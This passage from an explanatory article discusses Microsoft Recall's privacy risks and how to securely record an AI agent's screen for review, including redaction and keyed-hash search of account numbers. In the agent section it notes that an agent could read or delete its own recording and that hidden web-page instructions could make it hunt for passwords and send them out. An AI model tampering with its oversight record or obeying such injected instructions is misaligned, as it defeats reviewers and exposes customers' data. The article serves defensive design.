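Other software companies have started blocking Recall themselves. According to Pixel Envy's *Microsoft Is Bringing Recall Back to Windows*, Beaumont found in April 2025 that applications still had no way to opt out of recording. So Signal turned to a copy-protection feature the next month. Brave also blocks Recall, as does AdGuard for Windows, a program that blocks ads and tracking.

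Signal's block protects messages only on a PC where the block is switched on. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested that Signal also warn users when someone else in a chat is running Recall, since users cannot otherwise know.

The University of Pennsylvania's information security office advised against the preview of Recall on 14 April 2025, eleven days before the general release. It cited "substantial and unacceptable" security, legal and privacy problems and strongly urged its Windows administrators to disable the feature. This was a year before TotalRecall Reloaded, but the legal and privacy objections apply however good the encryption is.

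### Who can run Recall, and what may replace it

GeekWire reported in April 2026 that fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, which limits how many archives there are to steal.

The label for those PCs is being phased out. Giret (2026), in *Microsoft and its PC Partners Are Phasing Out the "Copilot+" Brand*, noted in September that Microsoft had not used the name to market its latest Surface models. Dropping the brand doesn't remove Recall, but Microsoft's plans for the feature have looked uncertain all year. In January, Windows Central reported that the company was rethinking it. Huculak wrote that Microsoft wanted to develop the idea further, possibly under another name.

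In October, the website Windows Latest found one candidate, an unlisted app in the Microsoft Store. Its code name is Project Pantheon, and Microsoft tested it as Context Vault. Users choose what to save, such as a web page, file, copied passage or recording, so the archive includes a password only if someone adds it. They can then search the collection or ask an AI model about it.

The app has risks of its own. The tested version can use AI models in the cloud, whereas Recall keeps everything on the PC. The app can also open the collection to outside AI tools such as Claude and Cursor, which would give each of them legitimate access to the data. Huculak reported that Microsoft has considered encryption, a Windows Hello check and separate permissions for each application, but has not confirmed any of these or a release. Even so, early reactions were mostly negative, according to TechRadar's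 *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

*Windows 11* (2026), a German news report, said in November that Microsoft apparently plans to roll out Recall more widely after making some changes. If those changes leave the timeline program as it is, a wider rollout would put the same weakness on more PCs.

### When the archive records an agent

A recording of an agent has the same weaknesses, and the agent's work can make them worse. To pay Oduya Print, the agent signs in to a bank and may open a text file of credentials, the kind of document Recall saved in Piltch's August test. It also views other people's data, such as a customer's address in the inbox or a colleague's salary in the list of transactions.

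The argument between Hagenah and Microsoft also applies to agents, because if Windows trusts every program that runs under the user's account, it trusts the agent. An agent that can run commands could read or delete a recording kept in its own account, so a reviewer should not rely on a record that the agent was able to change. Hidden instructions on a web page could lead even an agent with no bad intent to search the archive for passwords and send them to someone.

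Whoever sets up the recording has four main ways to limit the damage.

If the agent works in a virtual machine with its own accounts, and only that desktop is recorded, the employee's private messages and passwords never enter the archive. The recorder can run inside the virtual machine, but it should send each frame straight to storage outside it. The archive will still contain customers' data, because the agent needs it for its work.

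**Keeping frames for a short time limits what a thief can steal.** At a thousand actions a day and 600 KB a frame, a week of recordings takes 4.2 GB and six months about 108 GB, so a thief who breaks into the one-week archive gets roughly a twenty-sixth as much. But some mistakes take longer than a week to surface. If the invoice allows 30 days for payment, Oduya Print may not complain until day 35. A company could delete most frames after a week and keep those from the bank's site for six months, which would take about 2 GB if they are 2% of the total. It would also have to delete the text of the deleted frames from the index, or any passwords in that text would remain there.

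The agent's account should be able to add frames but not read, change or delete them. The reviewer should sign in with a different account, preferably from a different computer, so that nothing running beside the agent can use the reviewer's session. Malware on the reviewer's computer remains a danger, but a search service that returns only matching frames and caps the number it releases in an hour would limit what the malware could take.

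Logging who searched, what they searched for and which frames they opened discourages colleagues from snooping. After a break-in, the company can also use the log to work out which customers to warn, provided that frames can be copied only through the search service. But the log will contain whatever reviewers typed, including account numbers, so it needs the same protection as the archive.

Protections vary by tool. Recall keeps its archive in the account that created it, and only the person who opted in can open it. OpenAI's Computer History stores its memory files unencrypted in the user's account, where an agent with file access could read them.

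### Redaction removes what the reviewer needs

A company could also try to keep sensitive values out of the archive. For an agent's recordings, this can defeat the purpose. The frame a reviewer most needs is the payment form showing the recipient's account number, and a good filter removes that kind of screen.

Recall's method is particularly bad for a reviewer. GeekWire wrote that Microsoft says Recall either blurs sensitive details or doesn't store them, but Microsoft's instructions describe only dropping the whole frame. When one account number triggers the filter, Recall also discards the amount, the payee's name and any warning beside the button. Piltch's August results suggest that Recall might keep the list of transactions, with 1,250.00 on it, and lose the page that shows where the money went.

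It is better to cover only the number, because the rest of the form stays readable and searchable. The software can use the text positions from OCR to black out the number, and can remove the same characters from the index.

Filtering out card numbers works only if the software recognises them, and OCR errors can prevent that. At an error rate of 2% per character, OCR misreads at least one digit in more than a quarter of 16-digit card numbers. A single wrong digit always makes the check digit fail, so a filter that relies on the check digit would leave those cards visible. A thief could then read the number in the saved frame, but a search for the number would not find that frame.

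Reviewers hardly ever need to search for passwords, so the software can remove them completely. Payment amounts should stay, because they are not very sensitive on their own and reviewers need to compare them. The conflict between privacy and review mostly concerns account numbers, card numbers and other identifiers that are both sensitive and needed to check a payment.

### Searching for a number the archive doesn't contain

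A hash function turns a string into a fixed-length code. The same string always gives the same code, and nobody can calculate the string from the code. An archive could store the code for an account number instead of the number itself and still find exact matches.

An ordinary hash is too weak to protect bank account numbers. British ones have eight digits, so a thief with a single graphics card could hash all 100 million possibilities in less than a second and find the match. A keyed hash also uses a secret key, so a thief who steals the archive but not the key cannot test the possibilities.

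In the example, it could work like this:

1. The software finds the account number on the payment form and removes any spaces or hyphens.
2. It computes the keyed hash and stores the code with the frame's time and the number's position.
3. It blacks out the number in the image, deletes it from the index and saves the frame.
4. The reviewer takes the account number from Oduya Print's original invoice and types it into the search tool.
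5. The tool computes the code for that number with the same key and finds the payment form.

The reviewer knows that the agent entered the right account, though the archive contains no account number. The table compares this method with simpler kinds of redaction.

| Reviewer's question | Whole frame dropped | Number blacked out | Number blacked out, keyed hash stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the form show 1,250.00? | No answer | Yes or no | Yes or no |
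| Did it show the account on the invoice? | No answer | No answer | Yes or no, if OCR read the number correctly |
| If not, whose account was it? | No answer | No answer | Only by testing known accounts |

OCR errors are again the weak point, because one misread digit changes the whole code. If OCR misreads 2% of digits, the search misses about one correct payment in seven. The search tool can raise its success rate to about 99% by also trying the 72 numbers that differ from the invoice in one digit, if every error swaps one digit for another. But a near match could mean either that OCR misread the form or that the agent mistyped the number. The black box in the frame hides the number, so the reviewer has to ask the bank. Accessibility text avoids OCR errors where the application supplies it.

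The key also needs protection, because anyone who has both the key and the archive can test all 100 million numbers as quickly as with an ordinary hash. It is safer to keep the key on a separate server that answers a limited number of searches. At one search per second, trying every account number would take more than three years.

Even without the key, a thief can see that the same code appears every month and guess that it belongs to a regular supplier, especially if the payee's name is still in the frame. The codes also don't support searches for part of a number, such as its last four digits. The software could store those four digits separately, but then anyone who stole the archive could read them.

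The software could instead check the payment before it redacts anything. If the company has a list of its suppliers' accounts, the software could compare the number on the form with the list and save the result, for example "matches Oduya Print". That would answer the reviewer's most likely question without a search, but not questions nobody thought of in advance.

For those cases, a company could keep an unredacted copy of the payment frames, encrypted with a second key that a reviewer could use only with a colleague's approval. This would preserve the evidence, but it would also keep the data that redaction was meant to remove, though fewer people could reach it. With either method, the company has to treat the action log the same way as the frames. If the agent typed the account number, the log contains it in full, so blacking it out in the frames doesn't protect it from a thief who takes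 both.
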